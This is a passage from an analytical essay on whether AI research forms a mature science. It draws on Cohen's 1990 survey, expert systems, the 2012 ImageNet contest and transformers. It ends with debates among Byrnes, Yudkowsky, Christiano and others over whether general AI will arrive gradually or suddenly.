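The labels alone show only that people wrote about different things. To show that they also worked differently, Cohen tested whether a paper's label predicted its methods, which the reader had recorded separately. One of these was the choice of example. An abstract example is a puzzle that isolates a single issue, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A natural example is a task people really do, such as understanding a sentence, and a synthetic example is an artificial version of such a task. The counts below are calculated from his percentages, and the figures in brackets are the counts expected if purpose and choice of example were unrelated.

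| Papers | Abstract example or none | Natural or synthetic example |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centred (104) | 79 (60) | 25 (44) |
| System-centred and hybrid (45) | 7 (26) | 38 (19) |

A chi-square test measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones. The difference in each cell is squared and divided by the expected count, and the four results are added up. Here the total is about 47, and chance alone would produce a total above 3.84 only one time in twenty. Cohen used finer categories and found that chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed less than one time in 10,000.

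Some kind of analysis was also more common in the model-centred papers (79%) than in the system-centred ones (43%). Among papers that described repeated trials on a task, 91% of the model-centred ones showed how well the technique worked, compared with 36% of the system-centred ones. But the modellers did this careful work on toy problems, while the system-builders took on realistic ones.

Another difference is that system-centred papers mostly tested their techniques inside a larger system. Cohen admitted that this is partly true by definition, since testing that way is nearly what made a paper system-centred.

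### Few predictions on either side

Only 25 of the 150 papers, or 17%, contained a hypothesis or a prediction. Cohen did not count proofs of how slow an algorithm could be in the worst case, because they do not show how often the worst case arises. If he had counted all 27 papers with such proofs, the share would have been at most 35%, which is still low for a science.

He also thought that modellers were better at this than system-builders. He grouped hypotheses with other signs that a researcher had expected something, such as follow-up experiments and reports of surprising results. These appeared in 22% of model-centred papers, 11% of system-centred papers and five of the eight hybrids, and his test gave a significant total of 10.5. But rebuilding the test from those figures shows that the eight hybrid papers account for about 8 of the 10.5. Without them the total is about 2.3, which chance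 could easily produce. The hybrids may have been better, though eight papers is a small sample. The evidence that the two main schools differed on this point is weak, and both seem to have made few predictions.

Cohen blamed the separation of the schools. Aircraft engineers use models to predict how a design will behave, but few AI researchers both had models and built systems. Some system-builders argued that intelligence is so poorly understood that researchers should write programs, run them and wait for surprises. Cohen answered that nobody can be surprised without first expecting something. He also doubted that benchmarks would help, because he thought they would lead to more demonstrations rather than more hypotheses. Herrmann and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2024.

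The survey's main weakness is that nobody checked the coding. Normally a second person would independently code some of the same papers, and the two would compare results. Cohen reported that this had not been done and published his criteria with examples so that readers could judge them. The risk of bias is greater because one reader recorded both the purpose and the methods. If he expected theoretical papers to use abstract examples, he may have been quicker to see them there. Even so, the difference in examples would probably remain after a check, because a second reader would have to reclassify the examples in about 27 papers, nearly a fifth of the sample, to remove it. The 17% figure could easily change.

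Cohen conceded that papers about method are "unpalatable" but thought they should be welcomed as a sign that a field is approaching maturity. Kuhn's account suggests the opposite, since researchers in a mature field have stopped debating their foundations. Later events support neither reading, because Rahimi complained about methods in 2017, when deep learning dominated the field. Such complaints seem to appear whether or not researchers agree on an approach.

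Cohen reported an objection from Matt Ginsberg, a theorist, who compared AI to medieval chemistry. People could try any recipe they liked for turning lead into gold, but they would fail until somebody invented nuclear physics, and AI theorists were trying to invent their field's equivalent. On this view, building systems was premature. A system-builder could answer that working systems were the whole point and that nobody needed the theory. No experiment could have settled this disagreement, because it was about the goal of the field.

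### The expert-systems boom

The table compares these decades on the four kinds of agreement. The entries are judgements, and those for the 1980s rely heavily on one conference.

| Agreement on | 1955–65 | 1965–80 | 1980–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Machine intelligence, but split between imitating people and engineering | The same split, plus common sense against strong performance | Split between formal theory and working systems |
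| Principles | Intelligence as symbol processing, after the dissenters left | Disputed: search, knowledge, statements, procedures | Still disputed, with neural networks returning |
| Methods | Programs as experiments | Heuristic search, LISP, later if-then rules | Shared languages, but two ways of doing research |
| Standards | A program performs a hard task | Disputed: toy tasks or real ones | 30% of AAAI-90 papers demonstrated performance |

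Expert systems are the strongest candidate for a consensus in this period. They grew out of the emphasis on knowledge in the 1970s. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and MYCIN diagnosed infections. Pressure from DARPA for practical results helped move research towards such real tasks. Businesses joined in during the early 1980s. The Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, used an expert system to work out which components each customer's computer needed, and new companies sold software and specialised machines for building expert systems.

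People who built expert systems agreed on a method: they interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Partridge had reason to call the routine production of such systems normal. But the agreement did not extend to the wider research field. Seventeen of the disputes in Newell's list were active in 1982, as the boom was beginning. American laboratories mostly ignored Prolog, while Japan made logic programming the basis of a large national computing project that began the same year. Researchers inspired by the brain were returning to neural networks. The boom is better described as a heavily funded consensus on methods within one branch of AI.

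The boom in expert systems did not last. Many of the systems proved expensive to maintain and failed on cases their builders had not foreseen. The market for specialised LISP machines collapsed in 1987, and investors and funders pulled back. Cohen's criticism may partly explain the disappointment, since a builder who has no model of why a system works cannot tell a customer when it will fail. The collapse of the LISP machine market is weaker evidence of a scientific failure, because cheaper general-purpose computers could by then run the same software.

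No new school had taken over by 1990. Only 45 of the papers in the AAAI-90 survey presented a system, though this probably understates applied work, which had had its own conference since 1989. Statistical methods, which neither theorists of reasoning nor builders of expert systems had favoured, had begun to do well in the speech-recognition contests.

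## The statistical consensus and its overturning by deep learning

During the 1990s, the statistical methods that had won the speech-recognition contests spread through most of AI. By 2010, the field looked more settled than at any time since the Dartmouth workshop. Then, within about two years of one contest, image-recognition researchers gave up the method nearly all of them had used.

### The move to data

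The computer scientist Nello Cristianini (2014) studied the rise of statistical methods as a paradigm shift, applying Kuhn's ideas to the contents of AI's longest-running conference series. He looked at the success stories a community celebrates, because newcomers learn from them which questions are worth asking and what a good answer looks like. When a field replaces its stories, it also changes its goals, methods and expectations. This approach can detect changes that topic counts miss, but someone has to decide which stories are important.

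*Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (Cristianini, 2019) dates the change to the late 1990s. AI's pioneers had hoped to discover the principles behind vision or language and build systems from them, much as engineers design spacecraft from the laws of physics. Their successors collected examples of the behaviour they wanted and let an algorithm find patterns in them. Earlier translation programs, for instance, relied on elaborate grammar rules. The new ones consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, with general rules only where these improved the results, as with dates and numbers. Translation and handwriting recognition were the early successes, followed by spam filters, spelling correction and product recommendations. *Are We There Yet?*, which grew out of lectures Cristianini gave in 2008 and 2009, attributes most of AI's successes in the preceding decade to statistical approaches.

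He thinks researchers got there by taking shortcuts. They stopped asking why a decision was right and asked only whether it was. They used data that already existed instead of paying people to produce it. They inferred what users wanted from what they clicked on. Researchers at a 1958 conference near London had set out both to understand intelligent behaviour in nature and to create it in machines. The statistical school mostly dropped the first goal, which must have made agreement easier, since its members no longer had to settle how people understand language.

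Other sources give different dates. MIT Technology Review tracked the words in 16,625 AI abstracts on arXiv and found a shift towards machine learning in the late 1990s and early 2000s, though few AI researchers used the server that early. *The Formation of the Statistical Learning Paradigm* (Shalizi, 2023) dates that formation to roughly 1985 to 2000. In the podcast *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell says researchers spent fifty years writing intelligent programs by hand and discovered "about a decade ago" that training them worked better. These dates probably refer to different events. The theory came first, then everyday research practice changed, and much later learning became the obvious way to build a whole system.

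### Opposite verdicts on maturity

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig treated the consensus as a sign of maturity in the field's standard textbook. In the edition published at the end of 2009, they titled their account of the years since 1987 "AI adopts the scientific method". They wrote that researchers now built on existing theories more often than they proposed new ones, and backed their claims with theorems or experiments.

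Further evidence for this view was that two Stanford departments seemed to agree on what to teach. The blog post *statistics vs machine learning fight* (2008) compared the machine-learning course in computer science with the statistical-learning course in statistics. It described their contents as extremely similar and the most interesting differences between the fields as institutional.

Sixteen months after the textbook appeared, Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, called AI "a field without a paradigm", using the word in Kuhn's sense. He thought computer chess had a paradigm, because an idea counted as a contribution if it made a program play better. He thought AI as a whole had none, because no definition of intelligence was widely accepted, and he blamed this for the gap between the field's ambitions and its results.

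Both verdicts were defensible. Russell and Norvig were describing methods and standards of evaluation, on which researchers largely agreed, while Burfoot was asking about goals and principles. A forecaster reading both in 2011 could have chosen either one, but she could not have learned from either that the main method in image recognition would be replaced in little more than a year.

One of Burfoot's predictions looks good in hindsight. He imagined a small community on the margins of linguistics that worked only on compressing large amounts of English text. He predicted that once it had a strong theory, it would reuse that theory for translation, parsing and other standard problems, and get dramatically better results than the specialists. Compression is closely related to prediction, because a program that gives the next word a probability *p* can store that word in −log₂ *p* bits. A word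 given a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a word given a probability of 1/2 takes 1. The loss that developers reduce when they train a language model is the same quantity in different units. Language models are therefore also text compressors, and they later outperformed specialised systems at translation.

He expected the compressor to contain a theory that researchers would refine by hand, with grammatical rules among its parts, but the successful compressors turned out to be neural networks. His prediction was a good guess about what would work, from someone who thought the field was immature, but it included no date.

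In 2013, after the shift to deep learning had begun, machine-learning researchers who asked whether their field was mature in Kuhn's sense concluded that the answer depended on which meaning of "paradigm" one chose. In one broad sense, a paradigm is a deep commitment to certain beliefs and values. One candidate for such a belief was that building a learning system means choosing the essential attributes for the machine to look for. Šekrst and Skansi, in *Machine learning and essentialism*, reply that this describes only some kinds of machine learning and often not deep learning. If they are right, deep learning dispensed with the belief that had come closest to uniting the field.

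### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran an annual contest with about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts. A system could give five answers for each photograph and was marked correct if one matched the label. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), explains that five answers were allowed because each photograph had only one label, and a system could otherwise lose a point for naming an apple that appeared next to the labelled strawberry.

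Six teams entered the classification task in 2012. The table gives each team's best result from the official page, ImageNet (2012). It leaves out an entry that the winners trained with extra data, which had an error of 15.3%.

| Team | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision (Toronto) | Deep convolutional network | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Fisher vectors | 27.0% |
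| XRCE/INRIA | Fisher vectors | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Extension of Fisher vectors | 29.6% |
| LEAR-XRCE | Fisher vectors | 34.5% |

The winner was almost ten percentage points ahead of the second, third and fourth teams, which were within one point of each other. With 100,000 test photographs, luck would typically move a score by little more than a tenth of a point. SuperVision's network, now known as AlexNet, also beat ISI on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, according to the ImageNet organisers' analysis, so a few easy categories cannot explain its lead.

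All five losing teams built on the same technique. They first described thousands of small patches of each photograph using measurements that people had designed, such as the directions in which brightness changes. They then compared these patches with a set of typical ones (Oxford used 1,024 types) and recorded how the photograph differed from them in a list of many thousands of numbers, called a Fisher vector. Finally, a simple classifier learned which lists go with which category. Only this last step used the category labels. Oxford described its own entry as "a conventional pipeline", which is how people talk about a method in a period of normal science.

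SuperVision's members, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, built a network that learned every step from the labelled photographs, starting from the raw colours of the pixels, with no measurements designed by hand. It had 60 million parameters. Five of its layers were convolutional, which means they slide the same small filters across the whole image, so the network can recognise a pattern in one corner that it learned in another. Three further layers combined the results. To keep the network from memorising its training data, the team used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the others cannot rely on them. Training took about a week on two graphics chips.

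Deep networks quickly took over the ImageNet contest. Nobody entered one in 2010 or 2011, but by 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% that year and to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers retired the classification task in 2017.

One reason for the speed was that researchers could reuse a trained network. In the 2014 ImageNet contest, several teams in the separate task of finding every object in a picture started from networks already trained to classify photographs. The change was less even outside image recognition. Koch and Peterson found that deep learning papers surged in 2013, but the topic list in AISTATS's *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics 2014* still has deep belief nets as one item among many, along with kernel methods, boosting and Gaussian processes. Even in image recognition, Fisher vectors,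 an older method, kept improving and performed strongly in every ImageNet contest up to 2014, according to the organisers' paper.

This change can be described without calling it a revolution. Like its rivals, SuperVision was trained on labelled examples to reduce its errors, then tested on photographs it had not seen. If the paradigm is statistical learning in Shalizi's sense, it survived 2012 intact. Darwiche (2017), in *On Model-Based vs Model-Blind Approaches to Artificial Intelligence*, stresses continuity even more, saying that the new applications rested on technology more than 50 years old and that the AI curriculum had hardly changed. Still, people who had spent years designing image measurements found that much of their expertise was no longer needed. The consensus about methods broke quickly, partly because researchers still agreed on standards, as they had in DARPA's speech contests.

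### What an observer could have seen in 2011

Neural-network researchers had kept working through the years of neglect. In the 1990s Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built convolutional networks that read handwritten numbers on bank cheques. From 2004 a small Canadian research programme under Hinton brought together people who still believed in the approach, and they soon found better ways to train networks with many layers. The group later wrote that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012.

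Some deep learning work was already succeeding before the ImageNet win. Dotan and Milli (2020) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. Speech recognition results shortly before the ImageNet win were also promising.

Most measures of maturity would have missed the shift to deep learning. Teams in the contest largely agreed on methods just before their shared method lost. Courses and textbooks reflected the statistical consensus. Publication counts showed the change only once it was under way. Klinger and colleagues found that topics were becoming more varied in the years after 2012, which is not an obvious sign of a takeover. A reader of Kuhn might have watched for a crisis, but the teams using Fisher vectors seem to have been content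 with their progress.

The old method may still have been improving in 2012, although its contest scores appeared to level off. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and the lowest error without a neural network in 2012 was 26.2%. But the 2012 test was probably harder. XRCE, which won in 2011, did worse in 2012 with its partner INRIA, even though the team reported a gain of about two points from better training when it tested on separate images. Amsterdam also reported a clear improvement over its own system of the year before. The apparent standstill was also visible only when the 2012 results came out, too late to serve as a warning.

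That leaves the small contests, the falling price of computation, and the arrival of much larger datasets. Lakatos's question would have been the most useful to ask, because it draws attention to a programme that keeps succeeding at new things, however few people belong to it. Someone who asked it in late 2011 would have had a reason to take neural networks seriously, but little reason to expect a ten-point lead the following autumn. She would probably also have found other small groups with a run of good results that came to nothing.

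After the win, the programme passed Lakatos's test more clearly. SuperVision's paper predicted that its results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics chips). The prediction was risky because the method had only just won its first big contest. It proved largely correct, although later winners also needed better network designs.

### Did performance decide it?

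Dotan and Milli argue that judging deep networks "better" already depends on a choice about how to evaluate them. They call the usual explanation, that researchers switched because deep networks were better, a "simple story". They refer to the main techniques, such as neural networks, decision trees and graphical models, as "model-types", and say that a researcher committed to one also tends to adopt the idea of a fair test associated with it.

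Suppose that increasing the training set from a thousand examples to a million reduces model A's error from 20% to 15% and model B's from 40% to 5%. B is better for a company with a million examples but much worse for a hospital with a thousand. Deep networks usually behave like B, so judging them by accuracy on an enormous dataset, with no limit on computation, favors them.

Dotan and Milli's best evidence that performance alone did not move the field is Schmidhuber's four contest wins, which should otherwise have had some effect before September 2012. They think ImageNet persuaded people because it was so large. In 2010 it had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories, while the established contest, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20. Sceptics had asked in 2009 why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when systems could not recognise even one well. After 2012 many researchers took it for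 granted that large datasets matter.

They also think choosing a type of model means choosing values. Methods that need a lot of computation favour rich companies and use a lot of energy. Methods that need a lot of data create privacy risks. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan may prefer a decision tree that people can follow to a slightly more accurate neural network.

Defenders of the simple story can make a good case about 2012 itself. The organisers had built ImageNet and set its rules before any deep network entered, so nobody designed the test to favour one. All the teams had the same photographs. SuperVision needed only modest computing power, and Amsterdam had also used a graphics chip to train its 2011 system for locating objects. A lead of almost ten points is also hard to attribute to taste. The earlier wins attracted less notice, but ImageNet was a bigger and harder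 test, so researchers were right to give it more weight. They hoped success on ImageNet would carry over to other tasks, and Hardt's comparisons of rankings suggest that it largely did.

Performance probably decided the first switch to deep learning, but by the end of the decade it was no longer possible to separate how good deep learning was from how much everyone had invested in it. By the figures Dotan and Milli cite, the computation behind leading results had doubled about every two years before 2012 and every three and a half months afterwards, which amounts to more than a hundredfold growth in two years. Companies wrote free software for neural networks and designed chips for them, and most young researchers learned no other methods. Each later comparison was therefore between a method backed by an industry and methods that few people were still improving.

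### One design for text, images and sound

At first, different branches of AI used different deep learning designs. Image researchers used convolutional networks, while people working on speech and text increasingly used recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one step at a time.

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer for translation. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant every other word in the passage is, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. A passage of 1,000 words requires a million such comparisons in each round, but graphics chips can do them at the same time because none depends on the result of another. A recurrent network has to process words one at a time. Within about two years transformers had become the standard design for processing language.

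In 2020, another Google team applied the transformer to images by cutting each picture into small squares and treating the squares as words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares 16 pixels across, gives 196 "words". Trained only on the ImageNet contest's photographs, the transformer did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, but it did better after training on 300 million images. This is the crossing pattern that Dotan and Milli had described the same year, and the winner again depended on how much data a laboratory could obtain. Speech recognition also adopted transformers, including OpenAI's Whisper, which was released in 2022 and trained on 680,000 hours of recordings.

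The AI field Newell knew had never agreed so widely on one method for so many kinds of problem. But nobody had derived from theory that a design for translation should also suit photographs. Superior accuracy can't fully explain the convergence, since convolutional networks do about as well under equal conditions. Convenience probably explains much of the rest. A laboratory that uses one design for everything can share software and chips across projects, and can train a single network on text, pictures and sound.

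## Why maturity might make sudden advances more or less likely

AI researchers agree on methods but disagree on principles, and forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from each. Some take the disagreement on principles to mean that general AI is far away, while others think it leaves room for one discovery to transform the field. Some expect the agreement on methods to make progress gradual, and others expect it to make progress fast.

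How soon general AI arrives and how suddenly it arrives are separate questions. Researchers could reach it soon through many small steps, or late through one large one. People often treat an argument about one question as if it settled the other.

### Disagreement as a sign of distance

The sceptical argument assumes that researchers need shared principles before they can build on each other's work, and that general AI depends on principles they still dispute. Scott Alexander's essay on Kuhn, *Book Review* (2019), illustrates the first assumption with a caricature of philosophy, in which an Aristotelian may find a new approach to bioethics that delights other Aristotelians, but the field as a whole makes no progress.

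In popular debate, the second premise is usually that language models can't become AGI, so researchers need a new paradigm. LeCun and Marcus both think language models are the wrong route. Concluding that the right route is far away requires a further step, which Alexander disputes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026).

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted until now will probably last about as long again. His figures match a simple version, in which a period that has lasted *t* years has an *s*/(*t* + *s*) chance of ending within the next *s* years. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years (3/12) and a 50% chance within nine (9/18). Deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has lasted sixteen years, so it has a 25% chance of being replaced within about five years.

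The result depends heavily on which past breakthrough the next one has to match. Chollet wants to replace neural networks, which Alexander dates to the 1950s. Counting from 1955, the same formula takes almost 24 years to reach a 25% chance of a comparable breakthrough. A new paradigm might also fall short of general AI, as earlier ones did. If only half of such discoveries would lead to general AI, the 25% chance falls to about 12%.

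Alexander also expects a new paradigm to catch up quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, and they now have the chips. A sceptic can accept all this and still think general AI is probably more than five years away, since a 25% chance of it arriving within five years leaves a 75% chance that it comes later. The argument from disagreement therefore supports later dates but gives little reason to rule out early ones.

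### Room for one decisive insight

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that AI researchers have not yet discovered a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". "Foom" is slang for a rapid jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, which is AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same design, without modification, let people invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one were correct and complete, programmers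 could turn it into a simulation that does what the cortex does, but existing simulations fall far short of that. Byrnes takes the conflict among theories as a sign that nobody has found the answer, which may still be simple.

Byrnes thinks that once a system of the new kind does anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of work, over zero to two years, to reach superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a human-level system.

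He expects the gap to be short because of how he thinks such a system would learn. Language models imitate human writing, so they are useful early but have little to imitate beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person, but little more to get it far beyond that.

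Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had long made a related argument from evolution. In the debate recorded in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but have not gone 10% of the way to the Moon. He concluded that a small addition to a design can bring many abilities at once.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already answered this in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for being useful in the way engineers want AI to be useful. Traits that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, while engineers who want general ability will accept higher cost or lower speed to get some of it early. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still found a small change with enormous effects, whatever it was selecting for. This shows that such changes exist, but not that engineers will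 come across one before building many useful intermediate systems.

Another objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable idea. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the base rate of large technological jumps low, and Byrnes concedes that they are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. These are weak comparisons because far fewer people were looking for them. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize for a proof. People have tried harder to solve it, which makes it a closer comparison to AI, but it has no accepted proof, so nobody can say whether the answer is simple.

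Even a simple idea can take years to turn into a useful system, as the transformer did. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes attributes the long series of improvements in language models, so far as it is real, to their reliance on data and computation. He doesn't expect a brain-like system to share that reliance. He also asks what bottleneck could hold up a new system for years yet still let it show promise. One possible answer is that researchers would combine the new method with imitation of human text, so the hybrid would be useful early and improve more gradually.

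### Why a crowded field might advance gradually

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concludes that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI first, and that it will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives.

To make this precise, he predicted that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently, so people would have a clear warning.

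Maturity affects the likelihood of sudden advances through the number of people working on known methods. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether a valuable secret could survive in a large industry. Christiano thought that the more people have already searched an area, the more work it takes to do much better there. He considered this a strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

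In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI would progress gradually, expecting its abilities to come from many specialised pieces. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's account of the later dispute, Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

Yudkowsky's best objection is that small changes in a design can have large effects. A system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs won't necessarily have 95% of the ability, and 95% of the ability won't necessarily have 95% of the impact. He gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If that number is 0.999, one neutron leads to an average of 1,000, counting itself, and the reaction dies out. If it is 1.001, the expected total has no limit. An AI that improves itself could cross a similar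 threshold.

Christiano replied that, before AI can improve itself on its own, people and AI together will already be improving it at a measurable pace. A system might double the speed of AI research, then double it again after six months, then after three, and so on. If this pattern continued, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first, so the progress he calls "gradual" can be extremely fast. He also acknowledged that a sharp jump is very likely if people at first refuse, for unrelated reasons, to use AI in AI research and later change their minds.

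The argument depends on crowding more than on consensus. If a field had plenty of people in each of several rival schools, progress might be gradual in all of them. Consensus matters because it leads most researchers to the same approach and leaves few working on others. The winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, for example, used a method that the other teams had neglected. Christiano's view allows for this, since he expects improvements to be easier where people have spent little money. But this means that a united field may make steady gains within its consensus approach and still be surprised by an advance from outside it.

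### One insight or ten steps

Two people can agree on the average date of general AI but disagree greatly about the chance that it comes soon. One might think it needs a single missing insight, which researchers have a 5% chance of finding in any year. The other might think it needs ten steps in a fixed order, with a 50% chance each year of completing the next one and at most one step a year.

If each step has a yearly chance *p*, then *k* steps take *k*/*p* years on average. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from that average, is √(*k*(1 − *p*))/*p*. For one insight with a 5% yearly chance, the average is 1/0.05 = 20 years and the standard deviation is √0.95/0.05, or about 19.5 years. For ten steps with a 50% yearly chance each, the average is also 20 years (10/0.5), but the standard deviation is only about 4.5 years (√5/0.5).

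| Chance of finishing within | One insight | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 23% | 0% |
| 10 years | 40% | 0.1% |
| 20 years | 64% | 59% |
| 30 years | 79% | 98% |

Success that depends on a single insight is more likely than in the other case to come very early or very late. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely should give an 11% chance of success within five years, all of it from the single-insight case.

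The two cases also differ in how much warning they give. After ten years without the insight, the average remaining wait is still 20 years, because the earlier failures don't change the yearly chance. In the ten-step case, observers can see the advance getting closer, and after eight steps the average remaining wait is four years.

Because the model allows only one step a year, the chance of finishing in five years is exactly zero, but relaxing this rule changes little. If researchers could attempt a step every six months, with a 25% chance of success each time, the average would still be 20 years and the chance of finishing in five would be about one in a million. A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out how much each step matters. If most of the impact comes with the tenth step, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the finishing date would be fairly predictable but the effects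 could still be sudden.

### When settled theory speeds things up

Kuhn thought that agreement on fundamentals saves scientists time, and *Book Review* illustrates how it can with an example from chemistry. If someone claims that a substance turned into a different one because it got colder, a modern chemist doesn't have to rediscover that temperature alone can't do that, and can go straight to asking whether the substance reacted with the air.

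In the ten-step case, suppose an accepted theory raises the chance of completing the next step from 50% to 90% a year. The average time falls from 20 years to 11 and the standard deviation from 4.5 years to 1.1, so progress becomes faster and more predictable. The ten steps still take at least ten years. To produce a sudden advance, the theory would have to let researchers take several steps at once, for example by calculating a finished design they would otherwise have reached through a series of prototypes.

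Progress can be fast without such leaps. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another of Alexander's essays, discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. It predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, an average of about 27 percentage points a year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours. But the model is built around computation, so it doesn't support the claim that agreement on theory speeds up progress.

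One objection is that AI has no theory of this kind, since scaling laws rarely help researchers choose a new design. A good theory could also reveal a limit on progress, as Carnot's did for the efficiency of heat engines.

Byrnes suggests how a theory could arrive and take effect quickly. Neuroscientists have published some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and nobody knows how to use most of them in AI. He thinks that once researchers understood in broad outline how the brain works things out, they could rapidly build in those details wherever they got stuck. Disagreement and consensus would then both contribute to a sudden advance, because the insight would come while the field was divided and the rest would follow quickly once researchers united around it. Something similar happened when Franklin explained the Leyden jar, although electricians then took decades to work out the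 consequences.

### Systems that nobody has to understand

Forecasters who treat disagreement as a sign that general AI is far off assume that people have to understand it before they can build it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption in *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that expert disagreement is a sign of an immature field, comparing AI research to alchemy, and that immaturity is reassuring in most technologies. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, an observer could rightly guess that they were not about to build a nuclear bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding in detail how it works.

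They think training breaks this link. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts a network's connection strengths, but nobody writes the strengths themselves or can tell from them how the network reaches its answers. A company can therefore make a more capable system without settling any of the disputes about how such systems work.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow bombs without knowing why they explode. Two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn that the bombs may spread radiation and kill distant civilians, and the other third call this ridiculous. This disagreement would reassure few people, especially if the explosions kept getting larger. The three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning are split in the same proportions, since Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence and LeCun dismisses the danger.

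The analogy removes a reason for thinking that powerful AI must be far away, but it gives no reason to expect powerful AI soon or in one jump. The supplement concedes that disagreement doesn't prove the book's thesis. The analogy also treats disagreement about risk as disagreement about how a machine works. Two researchers could understand today's systems equally well and still differ about the danger because they expect different future systems, or trust companies and governments to different degrees. The supplement contrasts this disagreement with the Manhattan Project, where it says "roughly 100 of 100" scientists would have seen a risk of catastrophe in nuclear war, but that figure is a guess, not a survey result.

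Immaturity is also less reassuring in other technologies than the supplement suggests. Engineers improved steam engines for half a century before Carnot explained what limits them. Nuclear weapons may be unusual in how much theory their builders needed. This weakens the contrast between AI and other technologies but strengthens the conclusion, because a lack of theory would then be a poor sign of safety in many fields.

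People also cite nuclear technology as a precedent for sudden jumps, but the analogy is weaker here. Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* argues that bombs and aircraft rest on insights into relatively simple physics, while general intelligence depends on many parts that interact in complex ways. A breakthrough in one part may therefore do little for the whole. If an economy consists of 100 equal industries and one of them grows tenfold, total output rises by only 9%. Byrnes would reject the comparison because he thinks one learning algorithm supplies nearly all the parts. The dispute therefore depends on whether intelligence has a simple core, which an analogy with bombs can't settle.

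The most serious objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that general AI may need a training method that nobody has thought of. Someone would then have to find it, and disagreement about what is missing would again be a reason to expect a wait. They could reply that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error across an entire planet. Their claim is therefore stronger for gains from enlarging and extending present systems than for gains that depend on a new paradigm.

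### What would tell the arguments apart

Each argument leads to different expectations about the years before general AI.

| Claim | Expected if the claim is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement means distance | General ability stalls until researchers settle their disputes | General ability keeps rising while the disputes continue |
| One insight is missing | Language models never manage long projects alone; an obscure, cheap method overtakes them within about two years | Language models learn to manage such projects by small steps |
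| Crowding makes gains gradual | AI spends years at a modestly useful level, and growth speeds up first | A new method in a well-funded area leaps past everything before it |
| Settled theory makes gains fast | New designs succeed more often once researchers accept a theory | Researchers accept a theory and the pace stays the same |
| Training replaces understanding | Ability follows computation and data, whoever understands the models best | With equal resources, companies that understand their models better pull ahead |

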